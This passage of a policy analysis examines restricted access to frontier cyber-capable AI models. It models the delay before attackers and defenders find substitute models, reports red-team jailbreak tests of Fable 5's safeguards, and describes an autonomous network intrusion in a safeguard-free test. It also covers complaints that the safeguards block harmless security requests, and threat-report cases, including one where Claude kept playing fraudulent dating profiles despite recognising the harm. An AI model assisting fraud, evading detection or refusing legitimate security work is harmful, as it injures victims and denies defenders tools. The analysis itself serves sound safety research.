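The rates for writing and testing patches had the most influence on the defender's welfare. The game treats a tested patch as a complete fix for the users who install it, which may be too generous. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), one AI agent repeatedly tried to repair software while another attacked it. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code. In one of those wins, the repair stopped the original exploit, but the attacker read the patch and found a way around it. The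 rounds came from continuing sessions, so they are not independent tests, but they suggest that a defender may have to patch the same flaw more than once.

### Who waits longest for a substitute

In Landolt and colleagues' game, the attacker cannot get the new capability until the lab releases it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, assumes that attackers and defenders without access both look for a substitute. They might steal the model, distil it, buy access through a middleman or wait for a rival to release something comparable. Restriction then delays each group for as long as its search takes.

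Commey gives each group a constant rate of success, λ, so the average wait for a success is 1/λ. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, have a rate of 0.95 a year and wait just under 13 months on average. Defenders without special access have a rate of 0.70 a year and wait about 17 months. Both rates are illustrations, not estimates.

The rates of separate routes add up. In a fictional split of the adversaries' 0.95, theft contributes 0.15, distillation 0.30 and rival models 0.50. If the provider stopped distillation completely, the total would fall to 0.65 and the average wait would rise to about 18 months. That delay is useful, but adversaries could still use the other two routes and might put more effort into them.

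To compare delays over many years, Commey adds up the time each group spends with a substitute and gives later years less weight. With a discount rate of ρ, access at time t counts for e^(−ρt). A group that finds a substitute at time T and keeps it has a discounted total of e^(−ρT)/ρ. Averaging over the possible values of T gives:

discounted access = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

Commey sets the discount rate, ρ, at 0.35. Under restriction, adversaries then get 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders get 1.90, compared with 2.86 for each group under immediate release. Adversaries therefore lose 0.77 discounted years and defenders lose 0.95. Discounted access rises with λ, the rate at which a group finds substitutes, so the group that finds them more slowly loses more from restriction at any discount rate.

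A policymaker may care more about a particular date. By time t, a group has a substitute with probability 1 − e^(−λt), and release adds nothing for those who already have one. If the capability is worth q to someone without it, the expected gain from release is:

q·e^(−λt)

After one year, the baseline rates give these results:

| Group | Rate per year | Chance of having a substitute | Gain from release |
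|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 61% | 0.39q |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 0.50q |
| Opportunistic attackers | Near 0 | Near 0 | Nearly q |

Defenders gain more from release than sophisticated adversaries do (first two rows), but opportunistic attackers, who lack the skill or money to search for a substitute, gain about twice as much as defenders. If a unit of capability does as much good with defenders as it does harm with sophisticated adversaries, the net benefit across those two groups is only 0.11q. Release then does more good than harm only if a unit does less than about 11% as much harm with opportunistic attackers as with sophisticated adversaries. The 11% figure leaves out the harm from being unable to withdraw open weights.

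The figure for opportunists is an upper limit, because not everyone who can download a model can run it. The developer of Kimi K3, a large open-weight model released in July 2026, recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips. Different rates can reverse the order of the other two groups, adversaries and defenders. If adversaries had a rate of 0.2 and defenders 1.5, release would add 3.7 times as much for adversaries as for defenders after a year.

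Commey then compares four policies: controlled access, a defender-first window followed by open release, immediate open release with safeguards, and open release with few restrictions. Skilled attackers can remove safeguards from open weights, but Commey assumes that the safeguards still deter many opportunists. At the baseline values, a defender-first window of 1.72 years scores −1.07, slightly better than immediate open release with safeguards at −1.11. Controlled access scores −1.46, and open release with few restrictions scores −1.96.

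These rankings change easily with the values assumed. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of values, and safeguarded open release came first in 44% of them, the window in 31%, controlled access in 18% and lightly restricted release in 7%. These percentages depend on which values Commey chose to try, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. Controlled access came first in 32% of cases when the range of values was wider, but in only 8% when it was narrower. It did best when opportunistic misuse was severe and adversaries were slow to find substitutes.

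If a hostile state already has an adequate substitute, restricting access to a capability does not limit what that state can do. Restriction may still keep the capability from amateurs, but it also deprives defenders of a tool while the state keeps its substitute.

### The chances of a defender-first window

In a defender-first window, selected defenders get the model before the public does. This early access protects people only after those defenders have found flaws and deployed fixes. Commey counts the window as a success if they finish before the public release and before adversaries find a substitute.

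Let μ be the rate at which defenders finish, λ the rate at which adversaries find a substitute, and τ the length of the window in years. Defenders finish at time t with probability density μe^(−μt). The chance that adversaries still have no substitute at that time is e^(−λt). Multiplying the two and integrating from 0 to τ gives the chance of success:

μ/(μ + λ) · (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

This is the same as Commey's Proposition 5. The fraction is the chance that defenders would beat adversaries if there were no deadline. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

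If defenders need six months on average (μ = 2), λ is 0.95 and the window lasts six months, the fraction is 0.68 and the part in brackets is 0.77. Defenders then have a 52% chance of success. The chance that adversaries finish first is 25%, and the chance that the window closes before either side finishes is 23%.

| Defender rate (μ) | Adversary rate (λ) | Window | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
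| 2 | 0.95 | 6 months | 52% |
| 2 | 0.95 | 12 months | 64% |
| 4 | 0.95 | 6 months | 74% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 12 months | 11% |

Doubling the defenders' speed helps more here than doubling the length of the window. With μ = 2, even an unlimited window would succeed only 68% of the time, because adversaries sometimes find a substitute before defenders finish. The last row is Commey's own example of a long window that achieves very little. A provider with a fixed budget might therefore do better to pay engineers to test and ship patches than to delay the public release by another six months.

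### Shared shocks, leaks and slow defenders

Commey treats the groups' searches for a substitute as independent, but a strong open-weight release could give adversaries and defenders one on the same day. Suppose such releases contribute 0.50 per year to the rate at which each group finds a substitute, with each group's total rate unchanged. The chance of having a substitute after a year stays at 61% for adversaries and 50% for defenders, but the chance that adversaries have one while defenders do not falls from 30% to 18%. In Commey's full comparison, a large gap between adversaries and defenders does disproportionate harm, so assuming independence probably makes controlled access look worse than it is.

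The window formula also leaves out leaks from the selected partners. Every partner adds people who could share a login or have one stolen, and outsiders gained unauthorised use of Mythos Preview. In a fictional example where each partner has a 1% annual rate of leaking usable access to an adversary, having 50 partners raises λ from 0.95 to 1.45 and lowers the six-month window's chance of success from 52% to 48%. With 200 partners, the chance falls to 37%. Project Glasswing had about 50 partners before its June expansion and about 200 after it.

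Extra partners also protect more software, so a smaller programme is not always safer. A leak of hosted access may be temporary, since the provider can close the account once it notices. Commey's formula treats a substitute as permanent, which describes stolen weights better than leaked hosted access.

The formula also describes a single representative defender, but real defenders finish at different times. If ten defenders each finish independently at a rate of 2 a year, about six of them will have finished after six months. The chance that all ten have finished is only 1%, even if no adversary ever finds a substitute. The 52% from the six-month example is a fair estimate of the share protected in time if damage is spread evenly across the ten, but it is far too optimistic if an attacker needs only one unprotected supplier to reach the rest. Organisations outside the programme may finish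 even later, because they have to wait for someone else's patch and then install it.

### Where the two papers disagree

Landolt and colleagues assume the lab controls how long the attacker stays behind, so a longer window always preserves the gap for longer. In Commey's analysis, the gap can close at any time, whatever the lab does. At Commey's baseline rates, including a rate of 2.5 a year for defenders finishing, Landolt and colleagues' 24-week window would give defenders a head start 58% of the time. If adversaries found substitutes fast enough and a head start were the only benefit, the best window length would be zero.

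Commey's baseline window is nevertheless much longer, at 1.72 years. In Commey's comparison, delay also holds back opportunistic attackers, who do not appear in Landolt and colleagues' game, and postpones the permanent loss of control that comes with open weights. The result is close to the two-year maximum Commey allowed, and Commey warns against reading it as a recommendation.

How quickly substitutes arrive may depend on the task. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) accepts that restrictions gain time but disputes how much. It cites tests that the UK government's AI Security Institute published just over three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. On expert-level cyber tasks, another developer's model scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%. But Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, reports a wide gap on ExploitBench, where Mythos Preview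 scored 57.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7. An attacker might therefore have a good substitute for one part of an attack and none for another. Commey's model cannot represent this, because in it a group either has an adequate substitute or does not.

The papers also differ in how they model defenders' delays. Landolt and colleagues separate finding flaws from writing, testing, shipping and installing patches, so they can use their game to show that faster patch testing matters more than faster reverse engineering. Commey combines the whole process into a single parameter, μ. This makes the formula easy to use, but it doesn't distinguish a company that cannot find its flaws from one whose customers never install updates.

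Neither paper closely matches how Anthropic now sells Fable and Mythos, because the two models differ in their safeguards and the vetted tier has no date for opening to everyone. Landolt and colleagues leave safeguards of this kind to future work, and the public releases in Commey's comparison are all open-weight models. In Commey's terms, a jailbreak would be one more route to a substitute, with a rate that depends on how well the classifiers resist jailbreaks. A defender whose legitimate requests the classifiers block would also have to search for a substitute.

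### What Project Glasswing has shown so far

Mosk used public records of software flaws to test the effects of early access. The study compared 13 companies and organisations that had Mythos Preview with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms exclude, over the six months before and after the April 2026 launch. Disclosures by the group with access rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 more flaws per firm each month. The increase was largest for high-impact flaws. A comparison with 26 large firms outside China, over a shorter period, found a smaller and less certain increase of about 40%.

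The additional disclosures did not slow repairs of flaws reported by an outside programme, which suggests that the firms could cope with the extra work. But Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them not yet public. Mosk's estimate comes to about 470 extra disclosures a month, so there may be a large backlog of unfixed flaws.

There is no clear sign yet that early access reduced attacks. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the firms' flaws within a month, and this share then fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms. The number of exploited flaws did not change relative to the other large firms, so the share fell mainly because the firms disclosed many more flaws that nobody was attacking. The number of zero-days, flaws that attackers were already using when they became public, did not change either. Mosk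 points out that attackers had probably developed most of the zero-day exploits before the launch, so any benefit may take longer to appear.

These results do not settle whether Landolt and colleagues are right. Their 24-week window lowers attack frequency by about a fifth. Mosk's data can rule out a doubling of exploited flaws but not a moderate rise or fall, so a change of a fifth could easily go undetected.

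The study did find displacement among independent researchers who are paid for reporting flaws. After the launch, researchers who had worked only on the selected firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' code. They were just as likely to remain active, and apparently moved to code where they no longer had to compete with Mythos, as the choice rule predicts. However, part of the fall may continue an earlier trend. Attackers might move towards less protected software for similar reasons, but Mosk did not test this.

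### What would have to be measured

The most important missing figure is how long each kind of attacker takes to find an adequate substitute for the restricted model on a particular task. The lag between a leading model and an open-weight model with similar scores only partly determines this time, because a skilled group might steal access sooner and an amateur might never get the open model running. Researchers would need the same figure for defenders, including time spent waiting for approval or trying to get past safeguards that block legitimate work.

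Providers could measure deployment more directly by recording when each partner gained access, when the partner confirmed a flaw, when it shipped a fix and what share of users had installed the fix by a given date. These records would replace μ with a measured distribution and show whether a few slow partners were undermining the window. Much of this information is private. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) warns that when a programme is completely closed, outsiders cannot tell whether the AI reduced total security work or moved it to the software's maintainers.

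The harm from opportunistic attackers is probably the hardest to estimate, because it comes from people who would attack only if a capable model were easy to get. Providers can count the accounts they catch, but not the people whom safeguards deterred. In Commey's trials, controlled access ranked first in 2.5% of cases when this kind of misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38% when it was in the highest quarter.

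## Controlled tests of what users can obtain at each tier

An attacker choosing a route to a capability has to weigh the route's difficulty against the capability's value. Controlled tests partly measure both. In some, experts attack a public model's safeguards and record how long the attack takes. In others, researchers give AI to some people but not to others and compare their work.

### Attacks on Fable 5's safeguards

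Before launching Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic wrote offensive cyber tasks, such as exploiting a software flaw or creating ransomware, and asked testers to get a model with safeguards to complete them. It chose tasks that two older models, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, could usually do, so a tester's failure was probably due to the safeguards rather than the difficulty of the task.

A universal jailbreak works on most or all cyber tasks, so an attacker can reuse it on one target after another, whereas a task-specific jailbreak gets the model to complete one task.

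| Tester | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, 1,000 hours | Two task-specific jailbreaks, none universal |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days on one jailbreak, about five more on a universal one | A Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, none universal |
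| 10a Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No ransomware |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then parts of longer tasks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of short tasks completed |

Much of this effort went into attacking Opus 4.8, not Fable 5. The public bounty used the same classifier as Fable 5, but Anthropic had to train a separate version of the probe, so the results may not carry over exactly.

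The public bounty's 1,000 hours average only 36 seconds per attempt. Both of its successful jailbreaks were on simpler tasks that also have defensive uses. Trajectory Labs got further in five days, although it had developed its approach on an earlier version of the safeguards. The work of one persistent team may therefore be a better guide to what a serious attacker could do than a very large number of quick attempts.

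The UK AI Security Institute made the most progress against the safeguards Anthropic launched. Within hours, it obtained answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but not reliably a complete one. The Institute was still testing when Fable 5 went on sale. It warned against using the time it took to measure the safeguards' strength, because it had little time to test and was still adapting its methods to long tasks.

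Another outside partner, which Anthropic did not name, tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques on single harmful requests, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. Together with the Institute's result, this suggests that public techniques did not work at launch but that experts could quickly develop a new one.

### Why "none found" does not mean safe

Suppose each of the 2,000 submissions to the private bounty had the same small, independent chance of success. If that chance were 0.15%, all of them would still fail about one time in 20, so the result does not confidently rule out a rate that high. At that rate, an attacker who made another 2,000 attempts, which an ordinary API customer could automate, would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

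Real attackers learn from their failures, so their attempts are not independent. The contestants also could not rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic's automated attacker, which could, got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic does not regard the 5% as a significant weakness, since some of the tasks were as simple as encrypting files on a remote server.

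The test results allow only a rough estimate of what a jailbreak costs. If a skilled tester charges $150 an hour (a hypothetical rate), Trajectory Labs' five days would cost about $6,000 for one person, not counting the earlier work. A criminal group could afford that, but it would be paying to get help from a version of Opus 4.8 with a task that an older model could usually do. None of these tests measured the cost of getting Mythos-level exploit writing out of Fable 5, which an attacker would most want to know.

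### Slow and detectable

A simple model shows why it can be enough to make jailbreaks slow and easy to detect, as Anthropic aims to do. On each attempt, an attacker succeeds with probability s, the provider closes the account with probability d, and otherwise the attacker tries again. The chance that the attacker succeeds before losing the account is:

s / (s + d)

If s and d are both 0.1%, the attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding. That chance falls to 9% if the provider becomes ten times better at detection, raising d to 1%, or makes jailbreaks ten times rarer, lowering s to 0.01%. Better monitoring can therefore reduce the attacker's chance as much as a better classifier, and it may annoy honest users less because it doesn't require blocking more of their requests.

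At 9%, an attacker would need 11 accounts on average, and vetted accounts would cost far more than consumer ones. The model overstates the provider's protection in one respect, because an attacker can practise elsewhere and arrive with a technique that works on the first attempt.

The provider also needs to respond quickly once it learns of a technique. After the report that preceded the June withdrawal, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). That figure covers one known technique and is weak evidence of how well the provider can block the next one. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks told SC Media that he expects such protections to slow attackers but not to stop those with the time and resources to keep looking for another way in (*‘Mythos-level’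 Fable model released to public*).

Companies and researchers also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. Soon after the launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 with a prompt, but Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic later proposed a severity scale from 0 to 4, based on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker can obtain it. If the attacker gains nothing over existing tools, the score is 0 regardless of the other factors.

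Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe if it had let a model find the flaw before anyone else could. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak can become less serious without any change to the model. The scale is useful for comparing reports, but Anthropic proposed it while defending its own product, and people can disagree about how a jailbreak compares with existing tools.

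### OpenAI's newer models

OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests that got past refusal fell from 41% to 8.5%. OpenAI describes this as an improvement in the model's own refusals, and it also has separate classifiers and account monitoring. The 8.5% is not comparable with the 5% for Fable 5, because the companies used different tasks and attacks.

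The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the Institute's newest test, which concerns what someone could do without any of these protections. The test uses Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the Institute built without deliberately planting a way in. The Institute turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the public versions.

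GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Human experts took five months to design the network, according to The News International's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra raises cyberattack fears after breaking UK security test* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

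Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that an error in the set-up gave the model a head start. A real company might notice the intrusion and cut it off, so the 12 successes probably overstate how often such an attack would work.

Even so, the result is well beyond what the Institute had reported six months earlier. In June, it found that Mythos 5 could take over "The Last Ones", a small simulated network with planted weaknesses, in 6 of 10 attempts. No model the Institute had tried, including Mythos 5, completed "Doing Life", a similar network with antivirus software and other basic defences. Mythos 5 also failed to complete a simulated industrial control system, which Mythos Preview had completed in 3 of 10 attempts. The Institute concluded that Mythos 5 could attack small, weakly defended company networks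 once it was inside.

Computing costs an attacker about $50 a run, which is negligible next to the money and effort needed to reach a model without safeguards, whether through a jailbreak, a vetted account or theft. If that access became easy and inexpensive, an attacker could try hundreds of companies and accept a high failure rate.

### Scores with safeguards on and off

In Anthropic's launch tests, Fable 5 made no progress on offensive cyber tasks. Anthropic says it set the classifiers to stop the model instead of passing the request to Opus 4.8, and that nobody tried to get around them. The result therefore applies to a careless amateur who asks openly for an attack and gives up when blocked. It does not apply to users like the UK Institute's testers, who got answers within hours.

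On ExploitBench, the Chrome exploit test, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. The model had often done some work by then, so someone who needed only a little help might already have received it. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 gained full control of the engine on more than half of the flaws.

Outside security work, the public model, Fable 5.2, can perform almost as well as Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reports that Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by AI agents, and attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. For cybersecurity and protein design, Anthropic published scores for Mythos and for its general-purpose model, Opus 5.5, which ran with safeguards off, but not for Fable.

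| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5, no safeguards | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench (cybersecurity) | 61.7% | 67.6% | 76.3% |
| CVE Rediscovery (cybersecurity) | 78.3% | 81.3% | 89.6% |
| Protein binder design in 24 hours | 79.1% | 82.6% | 85.1% |

Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 to vetted organisations in September, but by November its general-purpose model Opus 5.5 beat Mythos 5.1 on all three tests when run without safeguards. Safeguards on the public tier therefore have to cover more models over time, not just the strongest one. This may be why Anthropic still sends Fable's blocked cyber requests to the older Opus 4.8.

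### Who gains most from the capability

An uplift trial compares people who have access to a model with people who do not. The best trials assign people to the two groups at random, so any difference in skill or motivation between the groups is due to chance.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent trial with real laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted tasks that together resembled a procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core workflow, which was not significantly different from the rate in the comparison group.

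There were signs of a smaller benefit. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, and the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from reducing the chance of success by about a quarter to more than doubling it. People with AI also probably got further through the intermediate steps. So few people completed the whole procedure that the trial could easily have missed a real difference in completion rates.

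These novices used models from mid-2025, so the trial provides little evidence about Fable or Mythos. It does suggest that good instructions were not enough to make up for a lack of practical skill in the laboratory. Computer-based tasks remove that obstacle. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) uses them to compare experts, novices, novices with AI and AI alone. Testing the AI alone shows whether novices improve on the model's work or make it worse.

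Anthropic's trials used Mythos 5 or an earlier version of it, and the participants were mostly trained scientists. In a chemical weapons planning exercise, seven PhD chemists had the model and three had only the internet. The model gave the first group a moderate advantage, mainly by substituting for expertise they lacked. It also made arithmetic errors and stated invented figures with the same certainty as sourced ones. Anthropic found that users with more expertise benefited more from the model.

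Five teams took part in a biological version, each with a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled AI user. They reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but all five plans had critical gaps. The teams rated their own uplift, which people often judge badly, and they did not carry out their plans.

Anthropic's strongest result came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, were each paired with an AI expert and had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an engineered disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat every specialist team on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

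If the specialists and non-specialists had been equally good, non-specialists would still have taken the top two places in a ranking one time in five by chance, so this result is weak evidence of a real difference. The exercise does show that specialists had no clear advantage when everyone used Mythos 5. But no team worked without it, so the time saved is only the graders' estimate.

The weapons trials used a helpful-only version of the model, so the results are closest to what an insider or someone with stolen weights could obtain. A Fable 5 user would have received Opus 4.8's answers to most biology and chemistry questions.

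In cybersecurity, *Beyond Automation* (2026) paired 40 people by penetration-testing experience and randomly gave one of each pair an AI coding agent running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. It also ran the agent alone on the same network, with the same testing budget, and the agent did not get a foothold on any internal machine. With that model, someone without the skill to carry out an attack would have needed a human expert as well as the agent. GPT-6.2 Astra's success on Zero Energy suggests that this may no longer be true of the strongest models, though the two networks differed.

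Small trials can miss effects that matter. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of freelance developers repairing security flaws with AI help, set a target of 60 people to detect a medium effect, even though it tests each person under more than one condition, which usually reduces the number of people needed. A trial with 20 people in each group can reliably detect only a large effect, and one with ten chemists only a very large one.

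Together, the biology trials suggest that trained people working outside their specialism gained more than novices did, but the trained people also had a model about a year newer and did not have to do laboratory work. Cybersecurity may be different. If a model can carry out a whole attack on its own, it helps the least capable attackers most. Opportunistic attackers would then gain the most, and they are also the group that public safeguards are best placed to stop.

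### The cost to legitimate users

On average, fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions trigger a fallback, but the rate could be very high in security work. If 3% of all sessions were security work and 90% of those triggered a fallback, they would add only 2.7 percentage points to the average.

Public complaints fit this pattern. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, wrote that Fable 5 "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. Security researcher Matt Suiche said that asking for secure code triggered the safeguards. SC Media collected both complaints at launch, but they do not show how common the problem was. An Anthropic representative told Fortune (2026) that the company expected the safeguards to block some harmless requests at first and was working on improvements.

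In Anthropic's standard test for excessive refusals, Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of sensitive but harmless requests through the API. The test may miss cases where a harmless request is blocked and Opus 4.8 answers it instead, because the user still gets an answer, though from a weaker model.

Many of the harmless requests that get blocked fall within the safety margin around the classifiers' intended targets. Those targets range from clearly criminal work, such as ransomware, to high-risk work that honest testers also do, such as exploit development. The margin covers a large fraction of the activities that Anthropic considers low-risk, such as scanning public systems. Secure coding and installing patches should get through, so blocks on those are mistakes.

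In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, argues that users should compare Fable with Opus, not with Mythos. He says that without the strict safeguards, Anthropic would not have released Fable at all, and users would have had Opus 100% of the time instead of about 5%. This is a good answer for most customers, but it is less reassuring for a small company's security team, which may get Opus for nearly all its important work while facing attackers who have something better.

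According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1's safeguards aim to block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's but relax one restriction by allowing some searching for vulnerabilities. That helps defenders check their own code, but it also helps attackers who can already write exploits. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. Its tests covered harmful requests in general, so the gain for security professionals could be larger or smaller.

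### The November 2026 release pause

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Anthropic could instead have released the next model with a wider safety margin, which would have blocked more legitimate requests. With a pause, honest users avoid those extra blocks but go without the new model for all their work, including work unrelated to security or biology.

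A pause on general release does not by itself limit what insiders can access. Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. If vetted partners receive new models while the public waits, the pause will create a period of defender-first access with no fixed end.

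## Misuse observed on consumer and API accounts

AI companies publish threat reports about people who misused models on live accounts for money, politics or espionage. The reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the fullest published record of who attacks through the public tier.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All the hacking cases in the report involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, and Anthropic found none on Fable or Mythos. The safeguards may explain this, but Fable 5 had been on sale for less than three months when the period ended, and Anthropic had suspended it for part of that time.

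A biology case is better evidence that classifiers lead people to use weaker models. A researcher in a country where Anthropic does not offer its service spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers block such work on its stronger models, so the researcher used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models gave mostly clerical help.

### Six cases

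PromptSpy, in the last row of the table, comes from the May 2026 edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, a regular report by Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers and propaganda campaigns. The other cases come from Anthropic's September report.

| Case and actor | Route to the model | What the model did | Targets and result | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dating fraud by a Chinese app studio | API, through resellers | Played about three quarters of the profiles | At least 25,000 people in two weeks; losses not published | Not published |
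| Fake news by one person in Bangladesh | Script calling the API, 29 accounts | Wrote headlines, stories and image prompts | Rural supporters of one party; no sign of a wide audience | Anthropic's internal investigation |
| Spyware by an Iranian operator | Free chat accounts | Wrote and tested code | People in Iran; number of victims not published | Not published |
| Extortion by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Own accounts and stolen API keys | Nearly all the work in one breach | About 200 customers of one supplier, among others; data stolen | Not published |
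| Espionage by a group linked to the Russian state | Claude Code | Worked at every stage, with people choosing targets | More than 20 organisations; mail stolen from at least eight | Not published |
| PromptSpy, phone malware by an unnamed group | Gemini API | Decided where to tap on the victim's screen | Number of victims not published | The security company ESET found it |

The dating studio ran more than 20 apps and told users that every match was human. Claude played over 4,700 characters and sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The studio also paid real people to handle video calls and social media follows, which made the other profiles more convincing. Claude's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, so no single conversation revealed the fraud. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning identified the harm to users, including some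 who had disclosed a serious illness, but Claude stayed in character.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes earlier scammers, an organised crime network apparently in Cambodia, who tried to use AI to make their existing work more efficient and free of errors. The dating studio went further by having the model hold the conversations.

The fake news operation supported Bangladesh's Awami League, which lost power in 2024. Its operator wrote that "no one knows the news is fake" and planned to turn the stories into videos for viewers with limited literacy. Anthropic found matching videos on several channels but no evidence that they spread further. A French advertising agency produced far more, at least 8,913 articles on about 70 invented news sites. Most of those Anthropic identified also drew little response.

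The influence operations that reached the most real people already had an audience. A Russian-speaking operator used one Claude account to write material for a radio station in the Central African Republic, which broadcast it daily. AI makes propaganda easier to write, but operators still have to get people to see it. Similarly, as of May, Google had not found the propaganda people made with Gemini anywhere in public, and it saw no breakthrough in what these people could do.

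The Iranian spyware operator used free accounts to build software that recorded keystrokes and took screenshots, along with fake login pages, so an attacker may need to pay very little. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but it resisted less consistently when the operator split the work into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic does not say how skilled the operator was, so the case is weak evidence about what a beginner could do.

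ITPro describes a case from Google's September 2026 report in which a criminal used an AI coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of instructions to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of login credentials in under six hours. But the attacker had already broken into a company's cloud systems to run the campaign, so was probably not a complete novice.

In August 2025, Anthropic reported an extortion case. According to Particle.news' *Anthropic Reports Real-World Criminal Use of Claude, Tightens Safeguards*, the attackers targeted 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare, government and religious bodies. They used Claude to help decide how to break in and what to steal, and to draft ransom demands of more than $500,000.

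The 2026 extortion cases involved suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. One of them broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same attacker then collected login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another breach, the attackers used one stolen token to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

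One extortionist also claimed to have earned $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two of the companies they had robbed. If true, this makes it more plausible that a criminal could earn the CVE credit that supports an application for Red Team Access.

State hackers were using Claude Code in much the same way by late 2025. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed that November. The attackers connected Claude Code to ordinary security-testing tools, and the model ran the tools and decided what to do next. The attackers broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

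The Russian group in Anthropic's September report also used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, to rebuild the malware until they no longer did. Anthropic links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. The group mainly targeted Ukraine and companies that make drones, but it also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa. People still chose the targets and refined the automated workflows.

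PromptSpy is malware that itself uses the model. It sends Gemini a description of what is on the victim's screen and receives instructions about where to tap or swipe. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) had already reported other malware that used AI to change its behaviour while running. Google disabled the resources behind PromptSpy and found no apps containing the malware in its app store. PromptSpy may have reached very few people.

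### What the API adds

The dating studio needed an API rather than a chat app because its software had to talk to thousands of strangers at once and show the replies inside its own apps. PromptSpy also needed an API, because its requests came from victims' phones. Building a model into another product limits what the provider can see. Anthropic could read the dating studio's instructions and conversations, but not the advertisements promising that every match was human.

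The API mainly saved labour for the fake news operation. Each run of the script produced 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts, so the minimum output Anthropic reports would have taken about 100 runs. One person could have done that by hand in a chat window. Someone in Kenya did something similar, apparently in the chat app, asking Claude for political posts in batches of 50 and telling it to make them look spontaneous.

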